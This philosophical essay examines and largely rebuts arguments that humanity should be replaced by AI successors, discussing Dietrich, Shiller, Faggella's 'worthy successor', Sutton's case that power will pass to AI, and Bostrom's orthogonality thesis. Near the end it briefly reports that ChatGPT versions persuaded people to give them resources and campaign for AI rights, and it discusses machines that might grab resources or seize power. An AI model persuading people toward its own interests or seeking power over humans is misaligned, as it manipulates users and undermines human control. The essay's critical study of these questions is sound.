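Coyne and Berry (2000), who reviewed the book for *Nature*, thought its evidence was poor. In a 1992 survey that Thornhill and Palmer use, 29 percent of American victims were under 11, although only about 15 percent of the female population was that young. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rape evolved as a way of having children. Thornhill and Palmer also claim that women of childbearing age suffer more after rape than older women do, but Coyne and Berry found that in the original study women over 44 suffered just as much. They dismiss the side-effect version as empty, since playing the piano is also a side effect of evolution. In *Straw men and fairy tales*, Thornhill and Palmer (2003) reply that critics wrongly reduce their book to a "just-so story" about rape as an adaptation.

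Dietrich would gain little if Thornhill and Palmer, his main authorities on rape, were right in this dispute, because they don't draw his conclusion. They insist that a natural behavior needn't be inevitable, and they propose a course to teach young men to understand and restrain their sexual impulses, perhaps as a condition of getting a driver's license. *Response to Coyne*, a letter by evolutionary psychologists, defends the science in Thornhill and Palmer's book but expresses doubt that many of the proposed measures would work.

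### How much violence varies

An evolved trait can turn out very differently in different conditions. Cashdan (2013), in *What is a Human Universal?*, gives the example of leopard geckos, whose eggs produce more males when the nest is warmer, within a certain range. The sex ratio varies with temperature in a similar way in every family of geckos. Biologists call such a pattern a *norm of reaction*. Tanning in sunlight is a human example.

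Cashdan, an anthropologist, thinks much human behavior works like this, including some that is very harmful. Mothers who kill their newborns, for example, are more likely to be young and without support. When a harmful response is part of normal human nature, Cashdan argues, it makes more sense to change the circumstances that provoke it than to treat the individual as sick. *Evolution and Inequality* applies similar reasoning to rape and suggests that men's tendency to commit it depends largely on whether they grew up in risky and uncertain surroundings.

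Rape is harder to compare across countries than homicide, because so many victims never report it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Fifty two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour*, gives homicide rates for 2021 of 15 per 100,000 people in the Americas, 12.7 in Africa, 2.9 in Oceania, 2.3 in Asia and 2.2 in Europe. Individual countries differ much more. Jamaica's rate was about 50 that year and Japan's about 0.2. Europe's rate fell by 63 percent between 2002 and 2021, far too fast for genetic change to be the reason. Professional Security, a trade magazine, reports from the same UN research that the world rate fell from 6.9 in 2000 to 5.8 in 2021, though the data from some regions are poor.

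Over centuries the change seems larger still. The criminologist Manuel Eisner's estimates put homicide in western Europe at something like 20 to 40 per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages, compared with about 1 in the twentieth century. The psychologist Steven Pinker used these estimates in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) to argue that violence of nearly every kind has declined. (Pinker's title comes from the same speech by Lincoln as Dietrich's subtitle, "Building the better robots of our nature".)

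Pinker's critics point out that nobody knows medieval populations very accurately, and that modern surgeons save many people who would once have died of their wounds. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson thinks that Pinker's sample of prehistoric sites is unusually bloody. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study the statistics of rare events, argue that enormous wars are so infrequent that seventy years without a world war is no evidence of a trend.

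These are serious objections to Pinker, but they give little support to Dietrich's argument. If homicide rates in Jamaica and Japan really differ by a factor of a hundred or more today, human nature allows very different amounts of killing, however violent the Stone Age was.

The treatment of animals is better evidence for pessimism. People killed fewer than 7 billion chickens for food in 1961 and about 76 billion in 2023. But human nature didn't change in those six decades either, so it can't explain the rise. Dietrich gives no evolutionary account of slaughterhouses or deforestation, even though he begins with the harm humans do to other species.

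Dietrich could say that reform reduces violence but never ends it. In the 2011 version he admits that whole societies have come to condemn slavery and racial discrimination, and that many now protect nature at least in part. He claims there that humans are "morally bounded", meaning they are unlikely to rise above a certain level of goodness. That may be true, but nobody knows where the limit is. If the whole world had Japan's homicide rate, there would be about 16,000 homicides a year instead of 458,000. Machines might do better than that, but he expects some of them to be bad or defective.

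The fixity step is very plausible if it means only that some people will always kill. But the argument for replacement also requires that the harm left after the best reforms would be so great that people should give up on humanity, and evidence about the origins of child abuse and rape can't establish that.

### Weinberg's Problem

Dietrich wants his machines to carry on art and science, and he considers an objection that they wouldn't. He thinks the best way to keep them from drawing invidious distinctions, such as ethnic or religious ones, is to give them a purely scientific outlook from the start. They would be given the science that humans struggled toward from mystery and reverence, and would never have believed that the sun was a god or that thunder came from Thor's hammer.

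According to the objection, they would have emotions and full inner lives, but nothing would strike them as deep, only some problems as harder than others. Without awe or wonder, they would create no art or profound science, and would spend their days being good and looking after the planet. Dietrich calls this *Weinberg's Problem*, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote in 1977: "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless."

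Dietrich answers that the machines would discover philosophy. They would be conscious without being able to explain why, and they wouldn't know whether an action is right because of its results or because of the kind of action it is. Dietrich says no biologist today would go to Aristotle for advice, but philosophers would regularly drop in on him if he had an office down the hall. The machines would notice that these problems never go away and begin to wonder why, and Dietrich says "such wondering can turn to wonder".

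This shows at most that the machines could feel wonder, not that they would have string quartets. Dietrich could have replied more simply that children today are also given their science. Hardly any living physicist ever believed in Thor, yet many are in awe of the universe. Dietrich does mention that a scientific outlook needn't destroy wonder, but he calls the point "whiny" because he thinks science is also draining the meaning out of human life. Weinberg didn't draw that conclusion, and he ended the same book by saying that the effort to understand the universe lifts human life a little above the level of farce.

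Dietrich's reply also creates a problem for his proposal. If even the machines won't know whether right and wrong depend on results, the people who build them won't know either. Yet he is sure that people should bring about their own extinction because the result would be better.

Dietrich only partly answers the objection that machines incapable of cowardice would also be incapable of heroism. He lists heroism among the most admirable human qualities, and a sense of wonder wouldn't replace it.

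### Taking out the vices and keeping the virtues

In 2007 Dietrich suggested programming the machines with our best moral theories, which he thinks state truths that hold for everyone. His example is that harming others is normally wrong. He includes "normally" so that the machines can deal with defective machines. But they would also have to decide whether to stop lions from killing zebras, how many mosquitoes they may kill to save a child from malaria, and whether to treat a human who eats chicken as defective too. People who agree that harm is normally wrong disagree about all of these questions.

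Even if people agreed on a theory, they would still need a way to build it in. Dietrich expected researchers to work out the algorithms of the human mind, and then they could remove some of the parts that make people behave abominably. Engineers have since built AI mostly by training it on huge amounts of human writing, both good and bad, and nobody has identified which parts to remove.

In the 2011 version, Dietrich relies more on sympathy. He describes a "Copernican turn", in which someone realizes that other beings have hopes and fears like their own and therefore matter too. He thinks a machine as intelligent as a human would almost certainly be conscious, since humans are intelligent machines and are conscious. He also thinks a conscious machine that made the Copernican turn would feel sympathy. But someone can understand another person's hopes and fears without caring about them, as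 a good con artist does. And if intelligent machines must be conscious because intelligent humans are, the same reasoning implies that they would also be jealous.

It's also unclear whether anyone could remove the vices and leave the virtues intact. Dietrich thinks that much of human altruism comes from *group selection*, in which groups whose members help one another outcompete groups whose members don't, and that the same process tends to produce hostility between groups. Parental love raises a similar problem, since on Daly and Perry's account stepchildren are less well protected because parents prefer their own children. Art might suffer too. It's not clear that beings who had never felt jealousy would have written *Othello*, though they could probably follow its plot.

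Dietrich could reply that evolution may have produced loyalty and hostility together without making them inseparable, and that an engineer could build one without the other. The two seem partly separable even in humans. Cashdan describes the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with an anonymous stranger, who must accept whatever is offered. Researchers ran it in fifteen traditional societies and the United States. Players gave more in societies that depended more on markets, and the Americans gave nearly half. The Hadza, foragers who depend on sharing food with one another every day, were among the least generous to strangers. One explanation is that large markets depend on people trusting strangers, and that societies with such markets have spread norms of fairness that support this trust.

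But this kind of evidence weakens the fixity step even as it supports the feasibility step. If social norms can make people kinder to outsiders, then social reform can do some of what Dietrich wants machines to do. His argument requires vices that engineers can leave out of machines but that social reform can't remove from humans. Such vices may exist, but engineers might be able to remove them from humans too, a possibility that comes up again with Derek Shiller.

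Dietrich expects the machines to be better than people mainly because they would not be products of evolution. But they could start to evolve if they copied and redesigned themselves. Those that grabbed more resources could make more copies, and after enough generations the tendency to grab resources might return. Moravec expected his robots to face this kind of selection.

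## Shiller's case from the welfare of future generations

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humans should make way for machines mainly because human lives aren't very good, whereas Dietrich's reason is the harm humans do to everything else. Bodies wear out, minds slow down, and people get ill and die. They want things they can't have, and they give in to temptations they later regret. Shiller also cites human cruelty and environmental damage, but his argument could survive even if humans became harmless, because on his view a world of harmless people who still got arthritis would be worse than a world of beings who never did.

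Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in any morally relevant way they like. These minds could be conscious, fall in love and write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out humanity's vices. Evolution favored traits that helped human ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, and he sees no reason why a designed mind should inherit their aggression or prejudices. In 2017 he thought it reasonable to guess that AI would equal or surpass humans in every kind of thinking by the end of the century, which now looks cautious.

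The assumption about vices faces the same difficulties as Dietrich's version. The assumption about minds depends on whether machines can be conscious, and Shiller defends it only in a footnote. He argues that engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do. If they copied enough neurons in the right arrangement, the result would act as people do, and beings that act like people because of similar processes probably have similar experiences. This argument is decent for an artificial brain built neuron by neuron, but much weaker for today's chatbots, which learned to sound human by training on human writing.

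*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), from a project that Shiller now works on, gives some idea of how uncertain this is. The model starts from a one-in-six chance that a system is conscious, then adjusts it for the evidence according to different views of what consciousness requires. For the language models of 2024, the median result was 2 percent on a view based on similarity to living things and 57 percent on one based on complex thinking. The starting figure is largely arbitrary, so the exact percentages mean little, and future machines may be very different. But anyone planning to replace humanity with machines would want to narrow that range first, since a world of machines that felt nothing would contain no well-being.

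### Harming people who would not otherwise exist

Suppose a country can burn cheap coal for fifty years or switch to cleaner energy at a modest cost. If it burns the coal, its people two centuries from now will have lives worth 40 instead of 70. Burning the coal seems obviously wrong. But the two policies would lead people to take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive children at different times, and a child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm. After two centuries, probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The people with lives worth 40 can't complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

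Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the coal, and Shiller turns that conviction into a principle. He then adds a companion to it:

- **Future Nonmaleficence Principle.** People should not improve their own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if doing so would change who will exist.
- **Future Beneficence Principle.** People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if doing so would change who will exist.

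Shiller doesn't say why future generations matter. Perhaps they matter because it is good for there to be as many happy people as possible, or perhaps because whoever exists should be as well off as possible. He thinks most people accept the nonmaleficence principle, and that anyone who accepts it ought to accept the beneficence principle too.

### From not spoiling the future to improving it

Shiller calls the distinction between doing and allowing highly suspect. An obvious way to separate his two principles would be to appeal to this distinction and say that burning the coal does harm, while declining to build a utopia merely allows future lives to be less good than they might have been. Shiller thinks the distinction seems plausible mainly because it tends to go together with the distinction between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

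But the difference between doing and allowing seems to matter even when intentions are the same. If a driver rushing five injured people to hospital finds a man lying in the road, most people think it would be wrong for her to run him over, even though she would foresee his death without intending it. If she instead had to choose between rescuing five people in one place and one man in another, she could let the one man die.

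Shiller's best argument answers the objection that it is worse to lower people's well-being than to fail to raise it. When a choice determines who will exist, nobody's well-being goes up or down. A duty not to lower future well-being can then only mean a duty not to choose the future with less of it, which amounts to a duty to choose the future with more. One could reply that "lower" means lower than where things were already heading. But Shiller doubts there is any good way to tell where things were heading when the whole shape of the future depends on what people decide now.

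The best way to resist Shiller's argument is to give a different explanation of why burning the coal is wrong. Burning it causes droughts, and losing her harvest in a drought is bad for a farmer, whether or not she would have existed otherwise. On this account, the country acts wrongly because it causes suffering, not because it picks the future with the lower score. People who decline to build successors don't make the successors suffer. Shiller could reply that having human children causes suffering too, since every child will be ill at some point and most will grow old. That is true, but if this suffering makes it wrong to have children, the remedy is to stop having them, as Benatar recommends, which doesn't require building successors.

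Shiller also argues that counting harms to the future but not benefits would have unwelcome results. Almost every policy that affects the far future will do some harm, so if only harms counted, people could hardly do anything for their descendants. He is right that benefits must count for something, but they might count for less than harms, or they might excuse the accompanying harms without obliging anyone to make sacrifices. For example, a new railway can be worth the accidents it will cause even if nobody had a duty to build it.

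The phrase "future generations" also changes meaning during the argument. In the coal example it means the people who will live in the country anyway, whoever they turn out to be, but by the end it means machines. Suppose a mayor promised better lives for the town's residents. The mayor could run better schools, or arrange for happier people to move in as the old residents died off. Either policy would make the average resident better off, but voters would not feel that the second kept the promise. Perhaps they shouldn't mind, but that needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from what everyone thinks about coal.

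### Choosing better children

Shiller takes part of that argument from reproductive ethics. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of *procreative beneficence*. Savulescu and Kahane (2009) explain in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* that, under this principle, a couple who want a child have a significant moral reason to pick the possible child whose genes suggest they are likely to have the greatest well-being. If a couple have ten embryos from fertility treatment and one carries a gene for a painful disease, they have a reason to implant one of the others. Choosing another embryo doesn't benefit the one they reject, so the reason can't be that the choice makes a particular child better off.

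Shiller sees no reason to limit the principle to embryos. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the principle seems to favor the artificial child, and he thinks it is morally irrelevant that such children "do not emerge directly from our genitals". He adds a principle about future generations because later generations would benefit too. If people could create a perpetual utopia, the benefits would keep accumulating.

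Philosophers dispute the principle even for embryos. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) objects that Savulescu switches between claiming that parents have some reason to want the best for their children and claiming that they must try to produce the best child possible. This objection has little force against Shiller, who claims only that there is a strong reason. In *The best possible child*, Parker (2007) rejects the principle, though he agrees that would-be parents have important obligations concerning their children's foreseeable lives.

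Shiller has to stretch the principle a long way, which is a problem for his argument. A couple could probably raise their child's expected well-being slightly by using eggs and sperm from two unusually cheerful and long-lived donors. If they preferred a child who takes after them, few people would say they were ignoring a significant moral reason. Building a machine instead would depart much further from what they wanted. The principle also concerns only the child's own well-being, while Shiller's conclusion depends heavily on how much land and energy successors would use.

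Shiller concludes that once people can design artificial creatures who live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, people should engineer humanity's extinction so that the resources can go to the new creatures. He calls this the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*.

### What the numbers add up to

Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans, each with a life worth 50, or 20 billion successors, each with a life worth 90. Suppose also that the change would reduce the well-being of each of the 8 billion people now alive by 5 units, or 40 billion in all. How much the world gains depends on the theory of value. The table gives the results for the total view, for the *average view*, on which the value of a world is the average worth of its lives, and for a *critical-level view*, on which a life improves the world only by the amount its worth exceeds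 a threshold, here 20.

| Theory of value | Humans | Successors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 500 billion | 1,800 billion | 1,300 billion |
| Critical-level view | 300 billion | 1,400 billion | 1,100 billion |
| Average view | 50 per life | 90 per life | 40 per life |

On the total view, the gain in one generation is more than 32 times the loss. Even if creating happy beings mattered only a tenth as much as sparing people who already exist, the gain would be three times the loss. On a person-affecting view, the successors gain nothing by coming into existence, so the 40 billion is a pure loss.

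Most of the gain on the total view comes from the number of successors. Ten billion of them would exceed the humans' total welfare by 400 billion, and the other ten billion would add 900 billion more. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could vastly exceed humans in numbers and in several other ways. Some might resemble Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everyone to them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, an online commentary, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse a being who gets more out of resources than any human could with a crowd of beings who outweigh humans only collectively. Shiller's argument involves both kinds of advantage, and it matters which one supports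 his conclusion.

*Eigenism* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning "the temptation of replacement" and connects it to Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion*. On the total view, a billion people with deeply fulfilling lives would be worse than a hundred trillion AIs whose lives were barely worth living. This is a serious problem for the total view, but not for Shiller's comparison, because each of his successors has a much better life than a human does. Someone who gave up the total view for this reason and adopted the average view could still prefer the successors.

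*Eigenism* proposes instead that individuals matter most to a community when they bring something irreplaceable to it. This view might protect humans against many interchangeable machines, but it would hardly protect them against varied and original ones. It also implies that a person who is much like their neighbors matters less.

The figure of 90 depends on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when one gets what one wants, designers could very easily reach 90 by building beings who want only to count ceiling tiles. Shiller hopes for successors who are wise, loyal and deeply caring, so such beings would presumably not satisfy him. It is less obvious that good lives of the kind he hopes for would be easy to produce.

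### Extinction without force

Shiller suggests that people could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation could be much smaller than the last until nobody was left. He does not want anyone to kill themselves for the sake of the successors, or to force extinction on people who object. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial children. He leaves open whether people are obliged to do any of this, since they may have a right to decide what kind of children to have. He says only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

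These limits make the proposal much gentler than the phrase "engineer the extinction" suggests, but they don't follow from adding up well-being. In the example, if the lives of the 8 billion people now alive are also worth 50 units each, killing them all would deprive them of at most 400 billion units, far less than the gain of 1,300 billion. If the gain recurs in every later generation, almost any loss to the living is small by comparison. So Shiller needs some other reason to rule out killing, presumably that people have rights. That is sensible, but if rights can outweigh such a large gain, it is no longer clear that the size of the gain should decide whether humanity ends.

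Without force, the plan probably wouldn't work either. Suppose 99 percent of people chose artificial children, while the other 80 million had four children per couple, as did their descendants. Their numbers would double every generation and exceed 10 billion after seven generations, or roughly two centuries. Shiller makes the same point when discussing falling birth rates in *All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on an online forum. He writes that groups that have more children than they need to replace themselves will come to dominate. A voluntary replacement would therefore probably lead to humans and successors living side by side, and someone would have to decide how much of the Earth the humans could use.

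### Flaws, cures and variety

Some philosophers think human lives would lose their depth if everyone were healthy, brilliant and coolly rational, since part of a good life is managing to do something difficult. Shiller largely agrees, but replies that artificial beings can have flaws too. If looking for love and usually failing makes a life richer, designers can make artificial beings neurotic enough to have that experience. He also thinks humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to waste money so that they will appreciate being solvent later.

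This is convincing about cancer, but it doesn't show that anyone knows the right amount of misery. Designers would have to find that amount by trial and error on conscious beings. There is also something unpleasant about deliberately giving someone a gambling problem, even for their own good.

A more serious objection is that medicine and genetic engineering could improve humans, so there is no need to replace them. Shiller answers that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix. Genes and surroundings interact in complicated ways, so removing one flaw might create larger problems elsewhere. He adds that researchers are making much faster progress toward artificial intelligence than toward curing humanity's emotional troubles. That has remained true since 2017. But fast progress in making machines intelligent is weak evidence that anyone will soon be able to give them wonderful lives.

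His assumption about artificial minds also counts against his argument here. If artificial parts can do whatever neurons do, surgeons might one day replace a living person's neurons a few at a time and correct some of the flaws. Philosophers disagree about whether the result would be the same person. But it would at least be someone with a human past, and nobody would have to give up having children.

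Shiller's next reply is that even perfect humans would need resources such as food, space and possessions, and that agriculture already takes up a large share of the Earth's surface. This may well be true of biological humans. A brain runs on only about 20 watts, but the average person uses roughly 2,500 once heating, factories and flights are included. A successor could therefore be much less efficient than a brain and still use less energy than a person. But the reply depends entirely on successors being more efficient than humans, which Shiller's two opening assumptions don't include.

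The reply also depends on a theory of value, but Shiller officially takes no position on why future generations matter. If medicine raised the welfare of 10 billion humans from 50 to 90, the average view would give no reason to prefer 20 billion successors who were also at 90. The total view would, because it counts each extra happy being as an improvement.

The remaining objection is that humans add variety to the world, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Shiller agrees that covering the Earth with identical happy machines would be a loss. But he thinks designers could make artificial beings far more varied than humans, who mostly have similar bodies and goals. He also points out that humans have badly damaged the variety of nature. A large artificial population could live on some of the Earth's resources and leave the rest to recover.

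This seems to be in tension with a footnote in which Shiller considers also eradicating all animal life on Earth, to end wild animals' suffering and free resources for more artificial creatures. He calls this stronger thesis about as plausible as the one he defends.

Shiller also suggests that creating beings with worse lives merely to increase variety may be unfair. But he accepts that anyone with a life worth living has benefited from the choice that led to their existence. That would include a human with a life worth 50, so it is hard to see who has been treated unfairly.

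Finally, Shiller is willing to keep a token number of humans in small communities. In the example, 1 percent of the resources would support 100 million humans, and total well-being would fall by less than 1 percent, from 1,800 billion to 1,787 billion. Nobody could estimate the well-being of future machines accurately enough for such a small difference to be a good reason to replace those humans too.

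### Reading the argument backward

Shiller allows readers to treat the paper as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits its assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Rejecting a premise because of its conclusion has risks, but he suggests three premises a skeptic might reject this way: that people can create artificial minds and know that they have done so, that nothing about humans is irreplaceable, and that people owe more than very little to future generations.

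Shiller calls the doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that a better understanding of the mind could remove it. He thinks it would be arbitrary to treat naturalness as humanity's irreplaceable quality, and compares attachment to one's species with bias in favor of one's sex or race. He calls it extreme to think that people owe little to the future. But he omits another possible reply. Someone can think that people owe future generations a great deal, including a livable climate, and still deny that they ought to replace those generations with something happier. Shiller doesn't seem to favor reading the argument as a reductio, since he ends by asking humans to have "the grace to step out of the way".

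Few philosophers seem to have answered him directly. A short blog post, Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), calls his thesis naive about history, because humans have already improved their lives by becoming more artificial, through inventions such as language and writing. This is a reason for optimism about improving humans but doesn't address his point about resources.

Shiller now works at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and much of his recent work is about whether machines can be conscious. In a 2024 paper he argues that a digital system could have the right functional organization and still not be conscious, and in a 2025 paper he considers what to make of language models when the same chips interweave calculations for many conversations. In his forum comments, he says it isn't easy to say what separates good experiences from bad ones in minds very unlike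 human ones. Anyone who wanted to give successors wonderful lives would have to work that out first.

Shiller's later remarks about extinction don't settle whether he still accepts the thesis. He no longer thinks that preventing extinction is the best way to help the long-term future, because so much depends on the direction the future takes. He also says that people in general have reason to be concerned with extinction. Neither remark is about replacement by happier beings, and someone could make both while still thinking that humans should eventually let such beings replace them.

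## What it could mean for a successor to be more evolved

Shiller is clear that his successors would be better than humans because their lives would contain more well-being. Other defenders of replacement often call successors "more evolved", "higher" or "superior", which can mean several different things. Vox's definition of successionism, which Torres quotes, presents AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and, in the next sentence, as humanity's possible moral superior. Neither description implies the other, since the next step in evolution could be horrible and someone can be morally superior without being more evolved.

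The comparison step requires that successors do less harm than humans or make the world better in some other way. The table lists seven things people might mean by "more evolved" and how each bears on these two conditions.

| Meaning | How much harm the being does | How good its world is |
|---|---|---|
| Better adapted | No fixed connection | No fixed connection |
| Later in time | No connection | No connection |
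| More complex | No fixed connection | Matters only if it makes lives richer |
| More intelligent | Increases the power to do harm and to prevent it | Depends on what the being wants |
| Kinder | Reduces deliberate harm | Usually improves it |
| Capable of happier lives | No fixed connection | Improves it if the lives are in fact happy |
| Higher in moral status | No connection | Makes the being's good or bad fortune count for more |

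Kindness and happiness matter most here, and neither has much to do with evolution. A mind capable of being much happier than any human might also be able to suffer much more.

*Moral status* is how much a being's interests count. Most philosophers put humans at the top. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel compares the phrase "full moral status" to a gas gauge that can't read higher than full. He asks whether some future being might matter more than a human, perhaps by having more of whatever makes humans matter. Even if one could, its existence wouldn't automatically improve the world, since torturing it would be worse than torturing a human. Most people think humans have a higher status than dogs, but hardly anyone concludes that we should replace dogs with more humans.

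Higher status might still affect how resources are shared. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that this is not only a problem for utilitarians. Even if nobody violated anyone's rights, digital minds might have stronger claims than humans to state aid or scarce resources. But humans would still have to exist to receive even a smaller share.

### Why natural selection is not a ladder

Natural selection works because some organisms inherit traits that help them leave more offspring than others in the same surroundings. It doesn't tend to favor traits that are good in any other sense. Tapeworms descend from animals with guts, but they lost theirs because their hosts digest the food for them. Dietrich's infant-killing langurs may be very well adapted. All living species descend from the earliest life, so humans have been evolving for as long as bread mold has.

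Some lines of descent have become more complex, though most organisms are still bacteria. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the increase in complexity doesn't require a general drive toward it. The first organisms were about as simple as living things can be, so random change could make some of their descendants more complex but could hardly make any simpler.

Successionists nevertheless tend to treat intelligence as something like an evolutionary ladder, according to *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (in.gr, 2026), a Greek report on the movement. One version comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and is summarized in Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Life 1.0, which includes trees and insects, can change almost only through evolution. Life 2.0, mainly humans, can also learn. Life 3.0 would be machines that could redesign both their minds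 and their hardware. This is a useful way to classify living things by how easily they can change, but changing more easily doesn't make a being morally better, because one that can rewrite itself can remove its kindness as easily as its cruelty.

Coming later doesn't show greater worth either. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* places AI in a history of intelligence that goes back to the beginning of life, and suggests a principled case for dating general AI to the 1940s, when the first machines learned to predict sequences. One early machine, Palomilla, which followed a flashlight down a hallway at MIT, came later than Shakespeare but was not worth more than he was.

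Some technologists look to physics instead of biology. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous co-founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. Jezos argues that physics makes futures more likely when matter in them captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and he wants to help this process along. But even if physics makes an outcome likely, that doesn't make the outcome good. A forest fire also turns free energy into entropy, and people are right to put it out.

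AI is also not a product of natural selection, at least so far, and Dietrich argued that machines would be better than people because they were less evolved in this sense.

### Whether smarter beings would want better things

Intelligence is the most tempting of the seven meanings, because so much of what people admire about humanity depends on it. The main argument against relying on it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something a being wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

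His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it became more intelligent, it would find better ways to make them. It would understand that people object to being turned into paperclips, and would use this knowledge to predict how they would try to stop it. But better planning would not give it a reason to change its goal.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that successors would probably be bad. A machine trained on human writing might well pick up something like human goals. But the thesis means that a defender of replacement has to give some reason, other than the machines' intelligence, to expect them to have good goals.

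*Moral realists*, who think there are truths about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's opinion, can reply that better reasoners might discover more of these truths, just as better mathematicians prove more theorems. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a related argument in a case for AIs that pursue the good. It argues that, on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what people would want if they were ideally reflective, so someone who knows they would try to bring something about if they were wiser has a reason to do so now.

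This is a serious reply, and moral progress has often come partly from better reasoning. But a being would have to care about moral truths as well as discover them. A historian can know when courtiers at Versailles were supposed to bow without feeling any urge to bow. Some realists answer that nobody can really understand that an act is wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. But if real understanding requires that motivation, it's no longer obvious that a brilliant planner would have such understanding.

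Some evidence also comes from people who reason about morality for a living. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60 percent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were only slightly less likely than those professors to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Machines might be less weak-willed than ethicists, but that would be a fact about their motives, not their intelligence.

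The realist also can't say in advance what the machines would discover. They might conclude that people have a right to go on existing. So the realist's reply is a reason to ask wise machines for advice about replacement, but not to replace humanity before hearing the answer. Forethought itself suggests a deal under which humans could stay, with current values governing the nearby region of space and distant places devoted to producing as much value as possible.

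It might also be hard to tell good moral advice from advice that is merely persuasive. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy, and notes that versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded some people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily making any philosophical discoveries. A far more intelligent machine would presumably be much better at convincing people it had discovered moral truth, even if it hadn't.

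### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who organized the Worthy Successor symposium, gives the most developed account of what being "higher" would involve. He defines a worthy successor as one with more "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity, as quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*.

The argument depends mostly on the word in parentheses, which implies that moral value follows from the other qualities. But being good at surviving doesn't ordinarily make anything more valuable. Sharks have been around for some 400 million years, and tardigrades, animals less than a millimeter long, can survive in the vacuum of space, but few people would want either to replace humanity.

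Faggella does ask for more than toughness. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), a Today's General Counsel digest of a report in Wired, describes an earlier gathering that he led. He wants a successor to be conscious and to have *autopoiesis*, which in biology means a living thing's ability to keep producing and maintaining itself. For Faggella it also includes developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls his outlook "axiological cosmism", and its central idea is that intelligence should expand what is possible and valuable in the universe instead of merely serving human needs.

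He calls what should expand *potentia*, a word he borrows from Spinoza. It means roughly all the abilities that living things use to survive, from claws and eyesight to language and science, along with those that nothing has developed yet. Shapiro, who used to believe that humanity was a stepping stone, understands potentia only as something like "the spark of life".

Faggella thinks human-like values are too narrow to guide this expansion. Kulveit quotes him hoping for a being that is "above man as man is above rodents". A mouse could never have understood what is good about music or astronomy, and if mice had kept the future mouse-like, neither would exist. By the same reasoning, humans are probably missing things just as far beyond them, and keeping humans in charge forever would prevent anyone from enjoying those things.

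There are quite likely good things that humans can't imagine. But human life still includes what is good in a mouse's life, such as being warm, fed, safe and near family, and adds other good things, such as music. The comparison between mice and humans supports a successor whose life includes most of what is good in human life and adds to it. It gives much weaker support to a successor that has replaced love and friendship with something unrecognizable.

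If people can't use human values to judge how good a successor is, they also have no way to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one. They could check whether it was more powerful than they were, but an unworthy successor would pass that test too. They could try to check whether it was conscious. Faggella's podcast episode with the cosmologist Martin Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness is surely necessary for a good successor, but it isn't sufficient, because conscious beings can do great harm, as Genghis Khan did.

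The series doesn't always advocate full replacement either. Its episode *Joscha Bach*, with the AI researcher of that name, says the series explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". An intelligence could deserve to steer the future without humans having to disappear.

### Sutton's case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. He set out his case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It starts with four claims:

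1. No government or organization controls the world, and people don't agree about how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Therefore power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans whom AI has enhanced.

Patel accepted all four claims, and they are fairly plausible. The last is the least certain, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. But intelligence differs much more between species than between people, and humans do have more power than chimps. The argument is about who will have power, though, not whether they should have it. Sutton recognizes this and says that succession could turn out well or badly, so he needs another reason to welcome it.

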